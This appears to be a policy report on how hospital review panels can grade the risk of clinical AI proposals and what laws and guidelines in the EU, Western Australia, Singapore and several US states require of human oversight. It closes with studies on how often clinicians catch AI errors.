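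Model risk has two components. Model influence is the contribution of the model's output relative to the other evidence for the decision. Decision consequence is the severity of the outcome if the decision is wrong. One of the FDA's examples resembles version B. A drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for monitoring after each dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home after dosing. Influence is high because the model alone determines who goes home, and consequence is high because a wrongly classified participant could have the reaction without medical help nearby.

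The FDA took these concepts from V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for judging the credibility of computer models used with medical devices. The society wrote it for physics-based models, such as a simulation of the stresses on an implant. The FDA acknowledges this difference and says it borrowed only the high-level ideas.

The borrowed method is harder to apply in hospitals because an AI system can change the other evidence used in a decision, whereas simulating an implant does not affect the result of a bench test. Version B cuts routine observations, so a sponsor who listed them as independent evidence would understate the model's influence. The panel should grade influence by the evidence that will remain once the system is running.

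The FDA issued the document as a draft on 7 January 2025, and the US health department's guidance database still listed it as a draft in July 2026. Even a final version would not apply to any of the four constructed proposals, because none produces evidence about a drug. But a panel can use the two components, and they distinguish the two versions of the alert well. Both versions have a high decision consequence. Version A's influence is medium, because the nurse can also consider the patient, the usual observations and the existing score. Version B's influence is high, because its score alone sets the schedule.

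For the scheduling tool, influence is high but the consequence is usually low, since most mistakes only make a patient wait longer. The scribe is harder to grade because its influence depends on who reads the note. It has less influence on the doctor who signs the note, having heard the consultation, than on a colleague who reads it a month later and might rely on a wrong dose.

### Singapore's three positions for a human

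AIHGle 2.0, the 2026 guidelines from Singapore's Ministry of Health, relates the human's role to the type of use. A human is *in the loop* if they must approve each decision before it takes effect, *over the loop* if they supervise the system and can intervene, and *out of the loop* if no person is involved when the decision takes effect.

With clinical, clinical-operational and operational use as the rows, the constructed proposals can be placed like this:

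| Type of use | Human in the loop | Human over the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Version A | Version B, if a nurse sees each reduction in time to cancel it | Version B as proposed, for low scores |
| Clinical-operational | Scribe, if a doctor checks and signs every note | Scribe, if notes enter the record unsigned and a doctor can correct them | Scribe, if notes enter the record and nobody checks them |
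| Operational | Scheduling tool, if a clerk approves each double booking | Scheduling tool, if a clerk watches the list and can change it | Scheduling tool as proposed |

This approach suits a health service because it starts with how staff will use the product. The same scribe appears in three cells, and the hospital chooses among them. The approach also prevents a sponsor from treating "out of the loop" as equally acceptable everywhere. A clinic could reasonably let software double-book appointments, with staff reviewing the results each month, while some health services forbid autonomous clinical decisions.

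However, the human's position is a poor measure of influence. A doctor who signs every note without reading it is formally in the loop, but the scribe has in effect written the record alone. The three positions also fit poorly when a system handles some results differently from others. The sponsor of version B could truthfully write "human in the loop" about its high scores, so the panel should ask for a separate answer about the low ones.

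### Victoria's six risk questions

The Victorian Department of Health published its six questions in May 2026 as Appendix 2 of its guidance on governing AI. After a proposal has passed the five questions about value and readiness, health services answer each of the six with yes, no or unsure, based on the intended local use.

| Question, in brief | Version A | Version B | Scribe | Scheduling tool |
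|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it a medical device under the TGA's definition? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Does it directly support or perform a clinical task in diagnosis, treatment or monitoring? | Yes | Yes | Unsure | No |
| 3. Does it automate a decision that a human used to make and that has a meaningful impact? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. Does it interact directly with patients or the public? | No | No | No | No |
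| 5. Does it handle patient health information in new or non-standard ways? | No | No | Yes | No |
| 6. Is it adaptive, or subject to updates that could materially change its performance? | No | No | Unsure | Yes |

These answers depend on further invented details. Both alerts run a fixed version inside the hospital's existing record system. The scribe sends recordings to its supplier, which has not said whether it might replace the underlying language model. The scheduling tool retrains every month on the hospital's appointment records.

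The department gives no score and wants health services to consider the answers together. Counting the yeses would be misleading, because version A and the scheduling tool would tie at two each. The scheduling tool's answers show a need to check which patients end up waiting and to check the tool again after it retrains. Version A's answers concern patient safety and device regulation. The department explains why it included each question. Its reasons for asking about automation include the risks that errors will spread and that staff will have fewer chances to use their judgement.

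The answers can lead to a limited set of checks or to a more extensive evaluation. For the latter, the department endorses a checklist by the Digital Health Cooperative Research Centre, Bayside Health and Macquarie University. Every system needs a minimum evaluation that covers matters such as benefit, privacy, cyber security and staff training. Because the answers produce no score, two hospitals could give identical answers and carry out very different reviews. The department accepts this because it did not aim to prescribe a uniform route.

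### Where the schemes disagree

| Proposal (constructed) | N12 matrix | FDA decision-support test | Influence and consequence | Human and type of use | Victoria's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | III | Device | Medium influence, high consequence | In the loop, clinical | 2 yes |
| Version B | III, arguably IV | Device | High influence, high consequence | Out of the loop for low scores, clinical | 3 yes |
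| Scribe | Outside if it only drafts notes | Unclear, probably administrative support | Medium influence, consequence varies | In the loop, clinical-operational | 1 yes, 2 unsure |
| Scheduling tool | Outside | Not relevant | High influence, usually low consequence | Out of the loop, operational | 2 yes |

The other three schemes distinguish between the versions of the alert, but the two device schemes barely do. Device regulators need to know what kind of product it is and how much harm its information could do. Both versions supply a prediction about the same life-threatening condition, so they look alike on those criteria. A review panel also needs to know what the hospital will stop doing once it has the prediction.

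The scheduling tool shows why a panel should assess influence and consequence separately. It has more influence over its decisions than version A has, because it makes them alone, but much less is usually at stake. If the hospital extended it to an urgent cancer clinic, its influence would stay the same, but errors would have more serious consequences.

The scribe's most demanding result comes from Victoria, mainly because of where the recordings go and what the supplier might change. These are good reasons for scrutiny, but they have little to do with influence on clinical decisions. If a panel recorded only an overall "medium" or "high", the record would not show which specialist should review the proposal.

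### How grading can go wrong

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that matrices built from ordered bands can give a higher grade to a smaller risk. To take an invented example, suppose a hospital rates likelihood as "low" if a tool makes fewer than 10 harmful errors per 1,000 uses, and severity as "low" if each error adds fewer than 10 days to a patient's stay. A tool that is low on both gets a low grade, and a tool that is high on one gets a medium grade. A tool that makes 9 errors per 1,000 uses, each adding 9 days, is then graded low although it adds 81 days in total, while a tool that makes 20 errors, each adding 1 day, is graded medium although it adds only 20.

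| Tool (constructed) | Harmful errors per 1,000 uses | Extra days per error | Grade | Extra days per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | Low | 81 |
| Y | 1 | 12 | Medium | 12 |

Tool X does almost seven times as much harm as tool Y but gets the lower grade. Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than chance when severe events tend to be rarer than mild ones, as is common in hospitals.

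His analysis concerned matrices of likelihood and severity, so it does not apply directly to N12, which has no axis for likelihood. That omission may be the larger problem for a hospital. The constructed alert stayed in category III after the silent trial, even though the local results doubled the number of deteriorating patients whom version B would score as low risk. An N12 category also stays the same whether a hospital uses the software on ten patients a year or 30,000.

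Defenders of matrices usually argue that applicants rarely have good figures when they first write a proposal, and that a rough grade is better than treating everything alike. This is persuasive if the panel uses the grade only to decide how thoroughly to review a proposal, because a tool sent to the wrong queue can be moved when better figures arrive. It is not persuasive if the panel uses the grade to approve a system or to rank competing risks. Wherever figures exist, the applicant should report them beside the grade.

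Even a short set of definitions is hard to apply consistently, as N12's own examples show. IMDRF put software that predicts the risk of colorectal cancer in category III and software that predicts the risk of stroke or heart disease in category II. It reasoned that colorectal cancer may be life-threatening and urgent in a high-risk population, whereas action on the risk of stroke or heart disease is not normally urgent. Another group of experts could easily have graded the two alike. In explaining the stroke example, IMDRF even cited the criterion for "critical" conditions, although the condition it described fits the definition of "serious".

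Another example, which resembles version A, is software that monitors elderly patients with several chronic illnesses through wearable sensors and tells their caregivers when it detects a fast heart rate or signs of a respiratory infection. IMDRF put this software in category I because IMDRF assumed that the information would not trigger immediate action. But a caregiver who learns that an elderly patient's heart is racing might well act immediately, and IMDRF's own definition of driving clinical management includes picking up early signs of a condition.

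The regulators also disagree about whether insulin dosing is time-critical. In N12, IMDRF placed software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal in category II, because the treatment is not normally time-critical. The FDA describes almost the same product in its 2026 guidance and considers the decision time-critical. IMDRF gave sound therapy for tinnitus a higher grade, category III, although a wrong insulin dose can kill. This follows from IMDRF's definitions, because the tinnitus software delivers a treatment and the insulin software only aids one.

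A panel can easily measure its own consistency. Suppose two members separately sort 20 old proposals into "full review" and "short review", and agree on 14. If each member chose full review half the time, they would agree on about 10 by chance, so they achieved only about four of the 10 agreements possible beyond chance. The members should then look at the six proposals on which they differed and rewrite the definitions that caused the disagreement. Some disagreement is useful because it often shows that the applicant has not described the workflow clearly.

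Sponsors often argue that a system deserves a lower influence grade because a person will check its output. This reasoning can become circular if the panel gives a low grade because of the checking, then asks for little evidence that the checking works because the grade is low.

Suppose the sponsor of version B promises that a nurse will look at every proposed reduction in observations. After the silent trial, the hospital expects the system to score 480 deteriorating patients a year as low risk. If the nurse cancels the reduction for 90% of them, 48 will still be observed less often. If the nurse cancels it for 20%, the number is 384. The sponsor has no basis for choosing either figure until the hospital tests the arrangement.

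Ignoring oversight altogether would be a mistake, because sponsors would have no reason to prefer a safer design and version A would get no credit for leaving the decision with a nurse. Part of version A's advantage holds even if nobody notices an error, since routine observations continue for every patient, and the hospital can confirm this from its records. The panel can give credit for such a safeguard as soon as it sees the workflow, but it should wait for evidence from the pilot before giving credit for a person's vigilance.

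Version A still needs scrutiny because it can do harm even though the hospital has removed nothing from the patient's usual care. As in the constructed pilot, a nurse who has correctly decided to call a doctor may then not call because no alert appears.

### A procedure a panel could defend

No published scheme is sufficient alone, but a panel can combine their best parts without building another matrix.

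1. **Separate the decisions.** The applicant lists each decision that the output affects, including what happens to patients whom the system does not flag. As in N12, the decision with the highest grade determines the level of review.
2. **Record the regulatory status.** The applicant states whether the product is a medical device in that country and for that use. The panel keeps this answer apart from the grade, because an unregulated tool can still have a strong influence.
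3. **Answer Victoria's six questions.** Each answer needs a sentence of explanation. A "no" needs a fact to support it, such as a contract term that fixes the software version.
4. **Describe influence and consequence.** The applicant assumes that staff accept every output, then describes the worst plausible result and the other evidence that would remain. Safeguards that work without anyone noticing an error can count at this point.
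5. **Add the numbers.** These are the patients affected each year and the expected number of errors of each kind, from local data if possible.
6. **Have two people grade it separately.** One should be a clinician from the kind of ward or clinic that will use the system. If they disagree, the higher grade stands until they have written down why the lower one is right.
7. **Grade it again after a pilot or a change.** Evidence that staff catch errors can lower the grade. A new threshold, software version, patient group or workflow sends the proposal back to the first step.

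The panel can use two conditions to set the level of review. A proposal gets a full review if staff accepting a wrong output could contribute to death, lasting disability or serious deterioration, or if a clinical decision takes effect without a person approving it. Other proposals get the minimum evaluation that Victoria requires of every system, plus any checks that the six answers show are needed. These conditions are cruder than a matrix, but an applicant can see exactly which fact led to the full review and can challenge it.

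Version A meets the first condition and version B meets both. The scheduling tool meets neither as long as it stays out of urgent clinics, so the hospital would mainly check who waits longer and what changes after each retraining. The scribe gets a full review despite its mild label, because a wrong dose in a signed note could seriously harm a patient. If that seems excessive for a product that many hospitals already use, the panel could reasonably do the full review once and give later requests from similar clinics a shorter one, provided the supplier has not changed the product.

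The procedure also needs a rule for "unsure" answers. The Victorian Department of Health tells health services to consult the relevant specialists early, such as those for privacy or clinical governance, but does not say what happens if the doubt remains. A stricter rule would treat "unsure" as the answer that brings more scrutiny until someone resolves the doubt. The applicant would name a person able to resolve it and the date by which they will. A silent trial could go ahead if it might settle the question and the privacy and research approvals were in place. Staff would not act on the output while there was still doubt about whether it could seriously harm a patient.

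Applicants in doubt may guess "no", so that answer needs a supporting fact. If nobody can resolve the doubt, the panel can narrow the context of use until the question no longer arises, or accept the higher grade permanently. In the constructed example of the scribe, the hospital would ask the supplier whether it intends to replace the language model. If the supplier will not commit, the answer to the sixth question becomes "yes", and the hospital plans to test the scribe again after every update.

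## What rules require of human oversight

An applicant needs to know which forms of human oversight the rules exclude before choosing one. A review panel cannot waive the law, and it usually cannot waive the policy of the health authority above it, which may be stricter than the law. A hospital has more freedom to depart from guidance, but should record why if it does.

The rules differ a good deal from place to place. Western Australia's health policy forbids version B of the constructed alert as proposed, but the EU's AI Act might permit it if nurses could see and reverse each reduction in observations.

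### Which health systems the EU AI Act covers

The main oversight duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply only to high-risk systems. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law also requires an independent body to assess that device. Manufacturers had long asked whether these duties applied on top of device law. EU lawmakers reached an agreement on 7 May 2026 that kept medical devices and diagnostic tests within the high-risk rules, and Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* considers the question settled by it. Most software that supports decisions about diagnosis or treatment needs an independent assessment under EU device law, so both versions of the constructed alert would almost certainly be high-risk.

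Annex III of the Act adds a list of uses that can be high-risk even if the product is not a medical device. In healthcare, these include deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, pricing health insurance and triaging emergency patients. A scribe that only drafts notes and the constructed scheduling tool are probably outside both groups. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amends the Act, explains that software meant solely for purposes such as service efficiency or automation does not serve a safety function.

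### What Article 14 requires of the system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists what the system must enable those people to do.

| What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean for the constructed alert |
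|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Nurses know that the alert missed 40% of deteriorating patients in the silent trial |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The screen reminds nurses that a low score does not rule out deterioration |
| Interpret the output correctly | The nurse can see which readings produced the score and how old they are |
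| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A nurse can restore the usual observations for any patient |
| Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe state | Stopping version B returns every patient to the usual observations |

The manufacturer of version B needs to give the last row some thought. A button that only switched off the model would not produce a safe state, because patients would remain on reduced schedules with nothing to detect their deterioration.

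These abilities are required only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, and the oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. Lawmakers set a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, where at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but nothing similar for healthcare. The manufacturer of version B could therefore argue that supervision is enough, provided staff see each reduction in time to cancel it.

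The developer may build an oversight measure into the product or specify it for the hospital to carry out. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe these measures, along with the system's expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also include performance for particular groups of patients. An applicant can ask a supplier for this information now, before the duty applies. If the supplier's answer is "a clinician should review all outputs", the hospital still has to work out which clinician will do so and how long it will take.

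### What Article 26 requires of the hospital

A hospital that uses a high-risk system has its own duties as the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets them out in full. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the consolidated text of July 2026, in which the article's opening paragraphs are unchanged.

The hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A person can meet one of these conditions and not another. In the constructed case, a well-trained nurse who needed a doctor's permission to restore a patient's observations would lack authority. A senior nurse with full authority over six busy wards would lack support if the hospital had not freed time for the task. The Act otherwise leaves the hospital free to organise its staff.

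The hospital must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, to the extent that it controls them. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately. The duty to suspend use affects the design of the service, because a hospital cannot easily switch off a system after cutting the staff who used to do the work.

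Article 26 also requires a hospital to tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. The duty to inform patients is narrower, covering only systems that make or assist decisions about them in the uses listed in Annex III. A patient whom software triages in an emergency department would be entitled to this notice, but a patient on a ward with the constructed alert might not be if the alert is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Other laws could still require the hospital to tell that patient.

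### The dates that now apply

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product laws, including the device regulations. Lawmakers said they changed the dates because of late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

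A system on the market before the relevant date may not be subject to the duties until its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments clarify the scope of this grace period. An applicant should therefore ask the supplier when it first sold the product in the EU and which later updates it considers significant. Public bodies should also check the separate transitional rule for systems intended for their use.

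Hospitals must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who operate or use AI on their behalf, whether or not the system is high-risk. The original Act required hospitals to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but lawmakers softened this in 2026 because they considered it too burdensome, particularly for smaller organisations.

The position of medical devices could change again before August 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would reform device law and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament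 would vote in December.

The dispute is about whether to move medical devices from Section A of that list to Section B. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, their own sector's laws are supposed to incorporate equivalent requirements later. When two parliamentary committees considered such a move earlier in 2026, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued that it would leave medical AI with a high-risk label but no meaningful high-risk duties. The industry association MedTech Europe supported the move. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argued that manufacturers already have to show clinical validity and monitor their products under device law, so a separate AI assessment would duplicate work without making patients safer. The association lost in May, but the device reform has reopened the question. In September, TÜV-Verband,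 Germany's association of testing bodies, warned of a "sector exit" in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026).

Both sides have concentrated on manufacturers, but moving devices to Section B could also affect hospitals. In the 2026 amending law, lawmakers say that the laws in Section B will incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. If devices moved, manufacturers might still have to make oversight possible, but hospitals might no longer have to assign it to competent people with enough authority and support, unless lawmakers added that duty elsewhere. Hospitals would be wise to meet the four conditions in Article 26 anyway, because oversight is unlikely to work without them.

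Even if medical devices keep their current place in the AI Act, the Commission can now limit particular duties under the Act where device law already gives equivalent protection. An applicant in the EU should therefore record when someone last checked the law.

### Western Australia's clinical decision-maker

Western Australia has a much stricter rule on final decisions, but it comes from health policy. Under WA Health's AI standard, a qualified clinician must make the final decision and carefully review the output before confirming it. The standard's examples are diagnoses, recommended treatments and confirming consultation records. The clinician also takes responsibility for the decision and its risk. WA Health separately forbids using AI to make unilateral decisions that affect patients.

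Version A of the constructed alert fits this policy, but version B does not. The sponsor of version B could comply by having a nurse approve every reduction. With 26,160 admissions scored as low risk each year, nurses would have about 72 reductions to approve each day, even if each patient needed only one. At two minutes each, this would take 2.4 hours a day. The sponsor would have to subtract those hours from the promised savings, and two minutes may not count as careful review.

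A sponsor would gain little by relabelling its product as something other than AI, because WA Health tells its organisations to apply the standard to other automated decision-making systems with an elevated risk. The rule on records also affects AI scribes, since a hospital could not treat their draft notes as confirmed records until a clinician had reviewed them.

If a system affects patients, its executive sponsor must be a clinical executive. Patients who question an outcome informed by AI must have access to a review process with human oversight. Patients should also be able to opt out, and the service must offer other care if they refuse or withdraw consent. Opting out could be difficult with the constructed alert, which scores every admission in the background, so its sponsor needs to explain how staff would exclude an individual patient.

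### Privacy law on automated decisions

Western Australia's Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Act 2024 adds legal duties for organisations whose automated processes use personal information to make significant decisions about individuals. According to WA Health's summary, the organisation must tell the person that it used an automated process, explain on request how the process contributed to the decision, and provide a way to request human intervention.

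The duties also cover decisions that a system has "materially assisted", so they may still apply when a nurse makes the final decision. Version A could be covered if the alert contributes materially to a significant decision about a patient's care. The sponsor should ask the hospital's lawyers whether a decision to review a patient counts as significant, and whether a general notice on admission would be enough.

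The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is narrower. Under Article 22, as adopted in 2016, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist, with tighter conditions for health data. Version A would probably fall outside Article 22 because a nurse decides whether to act. Version B might fall within it, if reducing a patient's observations counts as a significant effect. Approval by a nurse who looked at neither the patient nor the record would be a weak defence against the claim that a decision was solely automated.

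These privacy laws give patients information and a way to challenge a decision, but they do little for a patient who is deteriorating. If the hospital wrongly reduces a patient's observations, the patient is unlikely to know and may be too ill to ask for a human review.

### Singapore's mandatory oversight

Singapore's AIHGle 2.0 guidelines make human oversight mandatory for clinical and clinical-operational use. Guidelines do not have the same force as a statute, but a panel in Singapore would need a very good reason to approve a clinical system that nobody oversees.

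Both versions of the constructed alert would need human oversight, including for the patients whom version B scores as low risk. The scribe would also need it, but the scheduling tool would not, because it is operational rather than clinical.

A person over the loop, who supervises the system without making every final decision, can meet a requirement for human oversight. Some in Singapore's health system want doctors to keep the final decision. *Hospitals in Singapore cite AI model capable of predicting diabetic kidney disease*, an article from the country's public health technology agency, Synapxe, describes software that estimates kidney risk up to three years ahead. It treats the scores as references only and says that doctors must always make the final treatment decisions. A sponsor should check which level of oversight the guidelines' risk table gives for the particular use, rather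 than assume that either position applies.

### US state laws that reserve decisions for clinicians

Several US states require a person to make certain health decisions, though these laws often apply to insurers rather than hospitals. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers utilisation review, the process by which an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary. An insurer may not let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision and consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's circumstances.

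Texas's Senate Bill 815, in force since September 2025, bars companies that carry out utilisation review from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. They may still use such systems for administrative support and fraud detection.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 regulates the use of AI in therapy. A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates.

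None of these laws would settle whether a hospital could use the constructed alert. But a panel could borrow an idea from the Texas law, which restricts adverse decisions while leaving room for software to help approve care. In version B, the software could similarly add observations automatically, but a nurse would have to approve any reduction. Nurses would then spend their time on the change more likely to hurt a patient. Extra observations can also do harm, since they wake patients and take nurses away from others, but this kind of mistake is easier to correct.

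Utah, by contrast, permits pilots in which AI does part of the prescribing. One company's system can renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that another company's system could issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, and that physicians' checks would loosen in stages. The permission covers named companies and limited lists of drugs, so a hospital elsewhere could not rely on it.

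### How the rules apply to version B

| Rule | Status | Must a person make or approve each decision? | Version B as proposed (constructed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, due to apply to devices from August 2028 | No, but people must be able to oversee, override and stop the system | Needs a way for staff to see and reverse reductions in time |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Law | Often, if the effect on the person is significant | May need a real human decision or a valid exception |
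| Western Australia's AI standard | Health policy | Yes, a qualified clinician | Not allowed |
| Western Australia's privacy law | Law | No, but people can request human intervention | May need notices, explanations and a route to a human |
| Singapore's AIHGle 2.0 | Guidance | Oversight is mandatory, at a level that depends on the use | Needs oversight of low scores |
| California and Texas laws on utilisation review | Law | Yes, for the insurance decisions they cover | Not relevant to a hospital's observations |

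A sponsor could satisfy several of these rules by having a nurse approve each reduction. That might be the simplest way to comply, but the hospital would still need evidence that nurses notice when a reduction is wrong.

### Should a person have to make the final decision?

The first argument for leaving the final decision to a human is accountability. WA Health wants a clinician to take responsibility for the decision and the assessed risk, so that patients and regulators know who must answer for it. This is a good reason to name someone, but holding that person responsible is fair only if they could have acted differently. A nurse who has two minutes for each approval and cannot see why a score is low would take the blame for a decision that the hospital largely made when it bought the software. WA Health also requires a clinical executive, who could instead be responsible for the whole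 arrangement.

Patients' rights are another argument for having a person make the decision. The California Medical Association, which sponsored Senate Bill 1120, wanted physicians rather than algorithms to decide whether care is necessary. An insurer can refuse thousands of claims with the same software, and many patients never appeal, so a right to complain afterwards would protect only some of them. However, lawmakers can also protect patients by giving them notice and access to a person, as Western Australia's privacy law does, without requiring a person to make every decision first. This approach works better for a refused payment, which an insurer can later reverse, than for missed observations.

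Unusual cases are another reason for human oversight. Bee Yong Mong, who heads endocrinology at Singapore General Hospital, argues in Synapxe's article that medical AI must keep a human in the loop and not replace doctors. The article's reason is that treatment should depend on clinical experience and the patient's actual condition as well as the score. This argument is strongest for a clinician at the bedside and much weaker for one who sees only the model's inputs.

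Utah's Department of Commerce, however, defended its renewal pilot partly on grounds of access, because patients who wait for a renewal may go without their medicine. Without the AI, someone who cannot get an appointment may get no decision at all. The sponsor of version B could not make the same argument, since nurses already observe these patients. The sponsor could argue that the system would use nurses' time better, but that benefit does not justify the same risk.

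Other objections concern speed and the quality of joint decisions. In a 2025 *New York Times* article, *The Robot Doctor Will See You Now*, the researchers Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol cited studies in which AI alone did better than doctors using AI. They argued for dividing some work between AI and doctors instead of having a doctor check everything. If a reviewer overrides more correct outputs than wrong ones, requiring review makes care slower and worse. How often this happens varies by task and has to be measured.

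In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people often cannot perform the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look acceptable. He concludes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. He does not conclude that governments should simply automate the decisions.

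Green's proposal suits a review panel because it puts the burden on the sponsor before any patient depends on the arrangement. It also leaves open whether the clinician or the software is the safer final decision-maker. But the panel cannot use evidence of good performance to set aside a rule that reserves the decision for a clinician. If the sponsor of version B had excellent results in Western Australia, the proper course would be to ask WA Health to change its policy or authorise a limited exception.

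## How well clinicians catch AI errors

Sponsors often respond to worries about wrong outputs by promising that a clinician will check them. The clinician then has to reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, leads people to miss errors. People also override correct outputs, which gets less attention but can lead to more wrong decisions than automation bias does.

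Most of the evidence comes from experiments that gave clinicians wrong advice and recorded how they responded. Clinicians resisted from about a fifth to about nine-tenths of the errors, depending on the task and on what appeared beside the output.

### Doctors given wrong advice by language models

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited passages supported it, and gave a final answer. CORA's errors were its own, not planted by the researchers, and the invitation did not mention that some of its answers would be wrong.

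Mean accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, physicians kept the right answer only 31 times (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one passage seemed to support it. A passage could be about the right disease without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

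These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians already inclined to agree with CORA may have rated its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases.

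Physicians with the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Both groups had the same advice on three of the six cases, so the loss on the three altered cases was probably about twice the average across all six.

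The trial had no group without AI, so a panel cannot tell from it whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. A physician who ignored every recommendation would also have scored lower than colleagues with good advice. Some of the 14 points may therefore come from losing useful help rather than from believing an error.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI support. The key threshold was 25%. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the experts moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected an error in 29 of those assessments and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38.

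The paper gives this as an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. It therefore can't be compared directly with the 35% rate at which physicians gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong one from CORA. As a share of all decisions, CORA's rate would be 2.3% (17 of 736). A sponsor who quotes a low rate of automation bias should say what it is a share of.

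### Reviewing AI-drafted messages and notes

Checking a draft differs from choosing between two diagnoses because the draft may be fluent, mostly right and nearly ready to send. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained significant errors: one misspelt a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

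Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Five noticed the ketoacidosis. With so few participants, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, but even 49% would be poor for a mistake that could kill a child. 75% of the physicians believed the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent the flawed drafts unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one in five must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of checking would therefore overestimate how much its doctors check.

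Physicians may find more errors when checking is their only task, with no patient waiting for a reply and no inbox to clear. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians who audited 100 AI-drafted messages flagged errors in 57, while two versions of an automated checker flagged 43 and 36. Nobody knows how many of the 100 really contained errors, so the physicians' figure is not a detection rate.

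Evidence from real clinics is mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they sent. Many drafts in the simulated exercise went out unchanged, but the two findings may be compatible, because doctors in a pilot can ignore a draft and write their own reply, and their edits may concern length or tone rather than errors. Careful review also takes some of the time the drafts are meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on this problem using 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians.

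There is hardly any direct evidence on how well clinicians catch errors made by AI scribes. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of scribes have concentrated on time and workload and have not measured whether clinicians catch errors or even review the notes.

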